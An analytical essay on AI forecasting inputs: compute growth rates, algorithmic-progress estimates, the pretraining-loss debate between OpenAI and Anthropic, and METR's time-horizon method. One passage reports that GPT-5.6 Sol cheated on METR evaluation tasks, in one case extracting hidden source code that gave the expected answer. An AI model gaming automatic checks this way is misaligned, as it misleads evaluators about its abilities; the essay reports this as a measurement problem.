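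The broadest computing budget is the world's stock of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had bought the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025. OpenAI used about 1.7 million, or 10% to 15% of the chips in operation. The five frontier developers with the most computing power probably used less than half together. Much of the rest ran recommendation systems, cloud services, smaller companies' models and the like.

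Published growth rates differ partly because they measure different things. Even for training, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives growth of 4.1-fold a year for notable AI models of all kinds since 2010, while Epoch AI gives about fivefold for frontier language models since 2020. For the world's stock of AI chips, Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gives 3.3-fold a year since 2022. In the newest estimate, from October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* measures the capacity to run AI agents, which has grown much faster than raw computing power because newer chips are better suited to the work.

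| What grows | Growth per year | Years for a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | 4.3 |
| Capacity to run AI agents, latest year | 4.6× | 4.5 |
| Training compute, notable models, since 2010 | 4.1× | 4.9 |
| OpenAI's total compute, 2023 to 2025 | about 4× | 5.0 |
| World stock of AI chips, since 2022 | 3.3× | 5.8 |
| AI chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 7.5 |

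The last column is simple arithmetic, and no one knows whether any of these rates will last that long. But it shows that using the wrong row can shift a forecast date by three years.

Figures for the stock and for quarterly sales are easy to confuse. Sales add to the stock, so if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock will settle at the same rate. That seems to be happening. The stock tripled in 2025, and Li found 2.6-fold growth in raw computing power over the latest year. Epoch AI saw some evidence that sales growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown isn't statistically significant, and buyers may have been waiting for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

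### What a slowdown would cost

Most trend extrapolations take the growth of compute for granted. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen to METR's trend in task length, known as the time horizon, if the growth of computing power slowed. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon at 50% success, C is training compute, and A is the multiplier from better algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. F is whatever function turns effective compute into a time horizon. The second equation gives the speed at which algorithms improve, which rises with E, the compute researchers use for experiments. A positive β means ideas get harder to find, so researchers need ever more experiments to keep algorithms improving at the same percentage rate.

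If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Whitfill and colleagues then assume that training and experiments each take a fixed share of a company's research compute, which gives

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of (C + E)

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates, so under this model γ was constant too. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Growth rates here are logarithmic, so half of fourfold a year is twofold a year. A time horizon that had doubled every 7 months would then double every 14.

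In the second equation, algorithmic progress depends only on experiments. Whitfill and colleagues leave researchers out because a shortage of compute plausibly holds progress back more than a shortage of people, and because doing so simplifies the mathematics. But this rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems take over the research and improve algorithms faster and faster on existing chips. In this model, a company's algorithms would improve no faster even if it employed a million AI researchers. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and present their results as conditional on no such acceleration.

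They checked what happens if human researchers matter. Using estimates for OpenAI, including a staff that grows 1.6-fold a year, they found that halving compute growth lowers time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But this check covers only human staff. If AI systems do a growing share of the research, the supply of researchers could grow far faster than 1.6-fold a year, and the result could be very different.

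The effect of slower compute growth depends on whether algorithmic progress slows with it. The same check uses a value of about 0.95 for λ/β, so nearly half of the growth in the time horizon comes from better algorithms. If algorithms kept improving at their old pace regardless of compute, halving compute growth would slow the time horizon's growth by only about a quarter.

Whitfill and colleagues also tested whether γ is constant. They took two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers had used nearly the same algorithms at several sizes, and compared training compute with time horizons, most of which they estimated from other benchmarks. On logarithmic scales, the points lay close to parallel straight lines. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within each group, and 95% after a correction for how efficiently the developers had split compute between model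 size and data. The trend flattened somewhat at the top, and they don't consider the evidence decisive. The test also held algorithms fixed, so it can't show whether algorithmic progress depends on experiments.

For future compute, they used OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, as The Information had reported them, and assumed that growth would continue at the 2029–2030 rate afterwards. On this path compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and then slows. They compared the results with a simple continuation of the trend:

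- An AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029.
- An AI that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than on the old trend.
- Week-long tasks at 50% success come two years later, or seven if the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real and continues.

The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them falls after 2028. The slowdown hardly affects a milestone forecast for 2028, but it can delay one forecast for the mid-2030s by most of a decade.

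### Assumed growth and measured growth

Tom Davidson's 2023 model extended Cotra's to include AI that speeds up its own development. According to Astral Codex Ten, this moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Astral Codex Ten gives a single figure for the growth in effective compute that the two models expected, 3.6-fold a year. When Crox put Epoch AI's measurements into Davidson's model, the date became 2030. The measured inputs therefore moved the date by 13 years, compared with 10 for the feedback loop Davidson added.

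The AI Futures Model takes the projected path of compute as an input, which users can see and change. In their mid-2026 update, the forecasters wrote that they hadn't revised this input since December 2025. One forecaster, Brendan Halstead, had come to expect more AI spending than he did in December, so the projected path may be too low for the next few years. The forecast dates also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which wouldn't hold if a government restricted compute.

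A more recent Google DeepMind report, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), states its growth rates outright. It multiplies three annual factors: 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for better algorithms. The product is 11.25, which the report rounds down to 10. At that rate, effective compute becomes ten billion times larger over a decade.

The investment factor is the most questionable. Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. If it grew 2.5-fold every year, in five years it would be about as large as today's world economy. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, or 1.7-fold, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows this spending on course to exceed the cash they earn from operations by the end of 2026. Multiplying 1.7 by the hardware factor of 1.5 gives about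 2.5, which matches the measured growth in chip sales. Genewein and colleagues calculate that even without investment growth, the cost of a fixed AI workload would fall at least fourfold a year, or about a millionfold in a decade. Continued growth in investment therefore accounts for most of the difference between a million and ten billion.

Frontier developers have been able to grow faster than the chip industry because they started with a small share of its output. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, their compute grows fourfold a year from a 20% share while the world's grows threefold, so their share reaches about 80% within five years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. Sustaining fourfold growth would then require the industry to more than double its capital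 spending every year, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI has begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

That limit would come sooner under the October 2026 measurement. If the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold, the two companies' share of it goes from 20% to 80% in about three years, by the end of 2028. OpenAI's projections have the slowdown beginning at roughly that time. The slowdown isn't visible in the companies' budgets yet. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI.

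If growth in the developers' computing power then fell from fourfold to 2.5-fold a year, the time horizon would double every 10 to 11 months instead of every 7, according to the relationship that Whitfill and colleagues derived. Six doublings, from a day's work to about three months' work, would take 5.3 years instead of 3.5. A forecaster who thinks AI systems will soon do most of the research can accept the same compute growth but reject the delay.

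## How fast are algorithms assumed to improve, and measured against what?

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Forecasters have assumed that this gain is anywhere from 1.3-fold a year, in Cotra's 2020 model, to sixfold or more. Part of that spread is real disagreement, but much of it arises because the rate depends on how the forecaster measures ability and which older method they use for comparison.

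### A yardstick and a reference model

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give an exact definition. The gain from replacing an old training method A with a new method B is a function f, such that

training B with C / f(C) operations gives the same performance as training A with C operations

If the old method needs 10²⁵ operations to reach some score and the new one needs 10²⁴, the gain at that point is 10.

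The definition leaves three things open. It doesn't specify how to measure "the same performance", and a method that helps a model write code may not improve its knowledge of history, so the gain could be 10 on one test and 1 on another. It also doesn't specify the old method A, and the gain depends on which A is chosen. The gain may also change with C, in which case a figure from small experiments won't hold for large training runs.

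The AI Futures Project acknowledged the first problem in its mid-2026 update. Its website now shows the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, by default instead of effective compute. The group explained that effective compute can't be defined without some measure of ability, and that it increasingly doubted that a single figure for training compute determines what a model can do. Its model still runs on effective compute, though. To convert that to ECI, the group assumes that every tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points.

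### Less compute for the same ability, or more ability for the same compute

The method behind ECI comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right, so no single test covers a long period. Ho and colleagues joined 38 of them by assuming that every model has one ability level and every benchmark one difficulty:

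score = σ(α × (ability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%, and α sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The fit uses 1,324 scores from 179 models. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 a year.

To separate algorithms from compute, they used a second equation:

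ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The constant k measures how much ability rises with more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. Each year, ability at fixed compute rises by the change in b, and the compute needed to reach a fixed ability falls by a factor of exp(change in b / k).

Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained each family at several sizes with the same recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given ability fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six, each year. Measured in ability instead of compute, the same progress is about 0.3 units a year, a little over half of the total improvement.

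The two statements are far from equally reliable.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Ability gained at fixed compute, per year | Fall in compute for fixed ability, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× |

The estimates in the third column differ by a factor of about 1.5, but those in the last column differ by a factor of five because k is in an exponent. Ho and colleagues trust the Llama 3.1 figure least but saw no good reason to drop it. With statistical error included, their range for the fall in compute goes from no fall to a 50-fold fall per year.

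An error in k has little effect on a forecast while both trends continue, because the contributions of compute and algorithms must still add up to the 0.55 units that the best models gained. The error matters once the trends diverge. Compute accounts for about 0.25 of the 0.55 units with the average k but only 0.15 with the Llama 3.1 value, so a forecaster who uses the Llama 3.1 value will expect a compute slowdown to reduce progress less.

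The estimate also depends on which models are used. The sixfold figure is based on the models with the highest ability at each date. When Ho and colleagues instead used the models with the highest b, including some that used little compute for their ability, the rate was about ninefold.

### Where threefold came from

Most forecasts that assume algorithms improve about threefold a year rely on *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others. From hundreds of models released between 2012 and 2023, it estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance at predicting text halved every eight months. That is a 2.83-fold improvement a year, and about 22,000-fold over the whole period. The later sixfold estimate uses benchmark scores, which also reflect gains from training after the text-prediction stage.

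Newer models tend to be both bigger and better designed, so it is hard to tell from historical data which change improved their performance. Parker Whitfill, who also worked on the compute slowdown paper, has argued that correcting for this could cut the 22,000 figure by about a factor of ten.

Forecasts that assume different rates of algorithmic improvement soon diverge widely. Genewein and colleagues cite a range of threefold to sixfold a year and use threefold in their calculation of ten-billion-fold growth over a decade. Using sixfold would multiply the result by 2¹⁰, or about a thousand.

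### Most of the historical gain depends on scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain by testing individual improvements. They trained a small Transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, then changed one component at a time, such as the optimizer or the way the network encodes word order, and measured how much compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most changes gave less than a twofold gain. Together they gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, the kind of network that Transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap.

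They also included other researchers' estimates for three things they hadn't tested: better data (3×), better ways of splitting text into pieces (1.6×) and mixture-of-experts designs (2×), which use only part of the network for each piece of text. This brought the total to about 76-fold and left a factor of 290 unexplained.

Training the networks at several sizes closed much of the gap. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the trend lines gave a 77-fold advantage at 2017 compute levels, and a 352-fold advantage for an early Transformer at 2023 levels.

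The second innovation whose value grows with scale is a rule for dividing compute between network size and training data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase into bigger networks. In 2022 the team behind DeepMind's Chinchilla model showed that data should grow equally fast. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the correction was worth 3.7-fold by 2023. The remaining innovations add 2.6-fold, for a total of

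352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360

The two scale-dependent innovations account for 88% of this on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000.

The 352 is the weakest number in the calculation. It is an extrapolation from experiments whose largest Transformer had about 29 million parameters, tiny by 2023 standards. Researchers have also put far less effort into training large LSTMs well than into training large Transformers, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two trend lines by 25% in either direction, the two innovations still accounted for most of the gains.

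Their result changes what a growth rate means. Suppose that a network's error, above some unavoidable minimum, falls in proportion to C^(−p) for LSTMs and C^(−q) for Transformers, with q larger than p. An LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(q/p) to match a Transformer trained with C, so

gain ∝ C^(q/p − 1)

If q exceeds p by 1/3 and developers use 4.1 times as much compute each year, the gain grows by a factor of 4.1^(1/3), or about 1.6, annually, even without new inventions.

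Gundlach and colleagues get a similar figure, 63% a year, when they compare a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts Transformers with LSTMs. Compared with ordinary Transformers, the same models have a constant twofold advantage. Measured algorithmic progress can therefore keep growing exponentially even when developers gain nothing over the models they already have.

This matters for Cotra's forecast, which counts compute in operations with 2020 methods. GPT-3 was already a Transformer, so the switch from LSTMs can't reduce the compute needed for a 2020-style training run. By Gundlach and colleagues' accounting, improvements after the early Transformers multiplied compute efficiency by 3.7 × 2.6, or about ten, by 2023. Over six years, that is 1.5-fold a year, closer to Cotra's original 1.3 than to Crox's replacement of 3.0. Adding their estimates for data and text-splitting raises the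 rate to about 1.9-fold. Neither figure includes the reasoning models that arrived after 2023. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that these models' gains were equivalent to another tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though the models also need more compute to run.

A separate experiment gives a similar rate. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models using combinations of public model recipes and public text collections, one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better models a 3.7-fold gain. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

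That budget is about 50 million times smaller than Grok 4's. Patel and Han expect careful data selection to matter less for big models, which have spare capacity. They also think compute savings understate the value of model research, much of which went into making very large training runs possible.

| Estimate | Yardstick | Reference | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Text prediction | Language models since 2012 | 2.8× |
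| Ho and colleagues | 38 benchmarks combined | Earlier frontier models | 6× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Text prediction | LSTMs | 2.1× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Text prediction | Ordinary Transformers, compared with mixture-of-experts | 1× (no growth) |
| Patel and Han | Ten fairly easy question sets | 2019 model and data | 1.9× |

### A milestone 10,000 times away

Suppose that a milestone needs 10,000 times more effective compute than the largest training run so far. If compute grows by a factor g each year and algorithms by a factor a, the wait is

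years = ln(10,000) / ln(g × a)

| Compute growth per year | Algorithmic gain per year | Years to the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 6× | 2.9 |
| 4× | 3× | 3.7 |
| 4× | None | 6.6 |
| 2× | 3× | 5.1 |
| 2× | 1.7× | 7.4 |

When compute grows fourfold a year, assuming that algorithms improve sixfold rather than threefold a year shortens the wait by only 0.8 years. The wait in the last two rows differs by 2.3 years, depending on whether algorithmic progress slows along with compute growth, an assumption that forecasters seldom state. In both rows, compute growth falls from fourfold to twofold a year, which is half the old rate in logarithms. In the first, algorithms still improve threefold a year. In the second, their logarithmic rate also halves, so the yearly improvement falls from threefold to √3, or about 1.7, and the wait is exactly twice the original 3.7 years.

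There are two reasons to think algorithmic progress would slow if compute growth did. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better methods. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that some methods deliver their full gain only in large training runs, so smaller runs would miss part of the gain even from known methods. Most forecasts multiply a compute rate by an algorithm rate, which treats the two as independent.

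The row with no algorithmic gain is an extreme case, but it shows how a mismatched reference can distort a forecast. A forecaster who defines the 10,000 relative to today's models but applies a rate measured against LSTMs will count savings that developers have already made as future gains.

### Can pretraining loss be the yardstick?

In late 2026, the two largest AI developers disagreed publicly about how to measure progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) proposed that all developers track pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any further training. The post included OpenAI's loss figures since GPT-3.5. Developers could use loss, along with other measurements, to set common limits that nobody would cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough.

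Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that loss is calculated by giving a model the beginning of a text, such as "I really like", and looking up the probability it assigned to the word that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, so lower is better. A loss of 0.90, about what GPT-4o scored on OpenAI's own code, means the model typically gave the correct next word a probability of about 40%.

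In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss data and found a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

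Benchmark scores and loss improved at different times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to April 2024, when the yearly improvement of the best score rose by about 90%. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. When loss began to drop in 2026, ECI showed no matching change in trend. Anyone who estimates algorithmic progress from loss would therefore conclude that OpenAI made very little of it from 2023 to 2025, even though its models' ECI scores began rising faster in that period.

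In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, whose 2020 scaling rule came up above, responded for Anthropic by publishing the company's own loss curve. He calls loss "an excellent research tool" but objects to basing a limit on it. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers train a model to solve problems by rewarding its successes. Developers can also shift the figure by changing the training mix or the test format. And a cap on loss would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier.

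The first two objections apply to forecasting as much as to regulation, and the evidence for the first is strong. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 have about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives them capability scores of 127 and 149. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) tabulates Kaplan's other examples. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140, and GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower.

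The second objection also has support in OpenAI's data. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the curve doesn't correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer pieces of text are harder to predict, so a model's average loss per piece can rise even if the model is no less capable. Patel and Han avoided loss altogether because it can't be used to fairly compare models trained on different data.

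Whether benchmark scores show acceleration depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found none on one of its four measures, which gives models only five attempts at a programming task and no outside tools. The timing of the ECI break also depends on which company's models one follows. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a long-running thread on the forum LessWrong, nostalgebraist (2024) notes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The writer suspects that each break came from the company's adoption of large-scale reinforcement learning. If so, neither is evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development.

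gw (2026) makes a similar argument about the loss data in *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, pointing out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and proposing that its loss dropped in 2026 because it applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, a forecaster who extended the new trend would be treating a one-time catch-up as a permanent rate. Anthropic's curve fits this explanation fairly well. METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

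On December 5, three METR researchers hypothesized that loss and ECI disagree because models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long chains of reasoning. Benchmarks reward this skill, but loss doesn't measure it. If the researchers are right, models improve in at least two ways, and a single figure for effective compute has to weight them somehow.

A forecaster who chooses loss as the metric still can't get a rate of algorithmic progress from OpenAI's chart, because its horizontal axis shows dates. Raschka would prefer training operations. Without them, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the 2026 drop in loss came from better methods and how much from larger training runs.

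## Which measurement is extrapolated, and under what test conditions?

Forecasters who extend a trend without modeling compute or algorithms often choose METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a given success rate. Two horizons can be hard to compare even though both are in hours, because each depends on many choices METR makes about how to measure it. Some of these choices change the result as much as a year or more of AI progress would.

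### From a list of tasks to a number of hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method, and METR has since enlarged the set of tasks. Time Horizon 1.1, the version METR used for most of 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as spotting which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Writing a Python script to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour, and making a trading simulator run 30 times faster takes a working day. The longest tasks take about 30 hours.

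METR pays skilled professionals to do each task, times them, and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. An AI agent (a model plus software that gives it tools) then attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

METR fits a curve to the agent's results:

P(success) = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the human time for the task, σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the benchmark formula, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent succeeds half the time, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 80%:

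80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The 1/4 appears because an agent with an 80% success rate passes four times for every failure.

A March 2026 research note by METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours. Its figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, a tenth as long. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizons of early-2025 models were about a fifth as long as their 50% horizons. The claims "AI can now do 12-hour tasks" and "AI can now do one-hour tasks" may therefore describe the same test of the same model.

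METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works alone for 12 hours. It also doesn't mean that the agent has a 50% chance of success on every 12-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a 50% horizon mostly reflects which tasks are in the suite, and an agent that fails one of them will often fail it again.

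### Whose hours, and who marks the work

METR's contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they start each task with no prior context. METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. Kwa and colleagues timed people on a small set of changes to METR's own software, and contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A task that takes a contractor 40 hours could therefore take a maintainer between about two and eight hours. A forecaster who expects AI to do "a week of an engineer's work" has to say whether the engineer already knows the code.

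The human times are also noisy. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. METR's March note found that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. METR also ignores failed human attempts, which suggest that a task takes longer than the successful times show. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that counting them raises AI horizons by 28% to 47%.

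Automatic marking limits the suite to work that a program can check, and METR has found that agents do much worse when people judge their work as a whole. Automatic marking also lets models cheat. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer. METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

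The table converts some of these choices into months of progress, assuming that the horizon doubles every four months.

| What METR fixes | METR's choice | Another choice | Effect on the horizon | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50% | 80% | 5 to 10 times shorter | 9–13 |
| Human reference | Contractors new to the code | The code's maintainers | 5 to 18 times shorter | 9–17 |
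| Failed human attempts | Ignored | Counted | 28% to 47% longer | 1–2 |
| Cheating | Failure | Success | At least 24 times longer (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 18 or more |
| Task list | Public and private tasks | Private tasks only | 40% shorter (Claude Opus 4.6) | 3 |
| Kind of work | Software and research | Operating a computer by sight | 40 to 100 times shorter | 21–27 |

The last row comes from METR (2026), a January note in which one of the original paper's main authors listed the method's limitations. The author also estimated Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

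Most of these choices would shift the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. The shift doesn't matter if the forecaster states the milestone in the same kind of hours. But METR's line uses contractor hours and automatic marking, so it would give a misleading date for a milestone that someone pictures as a senior engineer's month of ordinary work.

METR's own error bars are also wide. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, which is about 15 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. METR's David Rein has stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy." The main reason is a shortage of hard tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, and METR calls any reading above 16 hours unreliable.

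The fitted curve gives odd results near that limit. In an experiment in METR's March note, the researcher altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made the results strictly better, but the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Most of the reasonable alternative fits in the note gave recent models lower 50% horizons, and many gave them higher 80% horizons.

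### The same model on two setups

METR limits each agent's time and tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and chooses the software around the model. These settings affect the measured horizon, but the formula for the horizon does not include the cost of a run. Some milestones, such as LEAP's AGI and the Automated Coder, have cost ceilings, so using a horizon to forecast when they will be reached requires a further assumption about price.

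A model's time horizon can depend heavily on whether it is allowed to reason in writing before it answers. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without this written reasoning, or chain of thought, and found a 50% horizon that was probably between 15 and 40 minutes. With reasoning and tools, the same model reportedly handles tasks that take a person a week. The ratio between the two figures isn't meaningful, because the task suites differ and Astra came close to the limit of what the quick-answer suite can measure. But a forecast for one condition is clearly a poor guide to the other. In earlier work, the same researchers had extended a trend for quick answers and expected horizons to reach 30 minutes around the end of the decade.

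In November 2026, whether an AI had solved ARC-AGI-3, a well-known test from the ARC Prize Foundation, depended only on the setup. The test puts a model in unfamiliar environments that people can solve. When it launched in March, the leading models scored under 1%. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard setup. ARC Prize verified the 100% score, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

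The standard score is also lower than the 79% that Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup. A reader who saw only the 100% and the 79% would rank the two models in the wrong order on that setup. If two forecasters had both predicted that AI would solve ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026, one could now claim to be right while the other was still waiting, unless their resolution criteria named a setup. Either choice is defensible, because an adapted setup better shows what a model can do with suitable tools, while a standard setup makes models easier to compare.

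### Seven months, four months or 3.6

The growth rate a forecaster extrapolates depends on which years of data they include. Extended from early 2025, the seven-month doubling trend of 2019 to 2025 reaches month-long tasks (167 working hours) in mid-2029. Kwa and colleagues found a faster trend when they fitted only 2024 and 2025, and it reaches month-long tasks around 2027. They had little confidence in the faster trend at the time because only seven leading models fell within those two years.

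Newer data favor the shorter doubling time. In November 2026, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report from The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a work week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. Going from a 40-hour week to a 167-hour month takes about two doublings, so AI would get there in mid-2027 if each doubling takes 3.6 months, or in early 2028 if each takes seven. AI would reach tasks of a full working year in mid-2028 at the faster rate and early 2030 at the slower one.

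The faster growth could partly reflect errors in the human times. ErnestScribbler reran the analysis with several treatments of those times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, although the horizons changed a lot. The reruns did not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger contractors. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and the doubling time could change. METR warns in its January note that most of the longest tasks have no timed human attempts, so a systematic error in estimating their times could distort how much AI progress seemed to speed up in 2025.

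Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem. They estimated how hard each task is for AI from the results of 26 models, and compared this with the time humans take. Difficulty rises fairly steadily with human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely rises. An increase in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore reflects much less improvement than an increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they see no reason why tasks longer than 30 hours should follow the same line as shorter ones. Even a perfect fit to past data wouldn't show that they do.

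For its November update, METR also tested models on work that requires judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. A forecaster who uses the 3.6-month trend to date the automation of AI research has to assume that models' judgment improves along with their performance on checkable tasks, or that the research does not require judgment.

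### LEAP's eight-hour question

LEAP asked its panelists when an AI would complete software tasks of eight hours or more with 80% success. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median answers of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Because the question included a measurement and a success rate, the groups were at least forecasting the same event.

The experts' answers are hard to reconcile with each other. They forecast 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, up from 1.5 in April, which is one doubling every seven months, METR's long-run rate. Getting from 3.4 hours to 8 takes another 1.2 doublings. If that takes until 2030, each doubling lasts at least two and a half years, so the trend would have to slow to about a quarter of its speed right after 2026. The superforecasters' answers imply a milder slowdown, to one doubling every 10 to 20 months.

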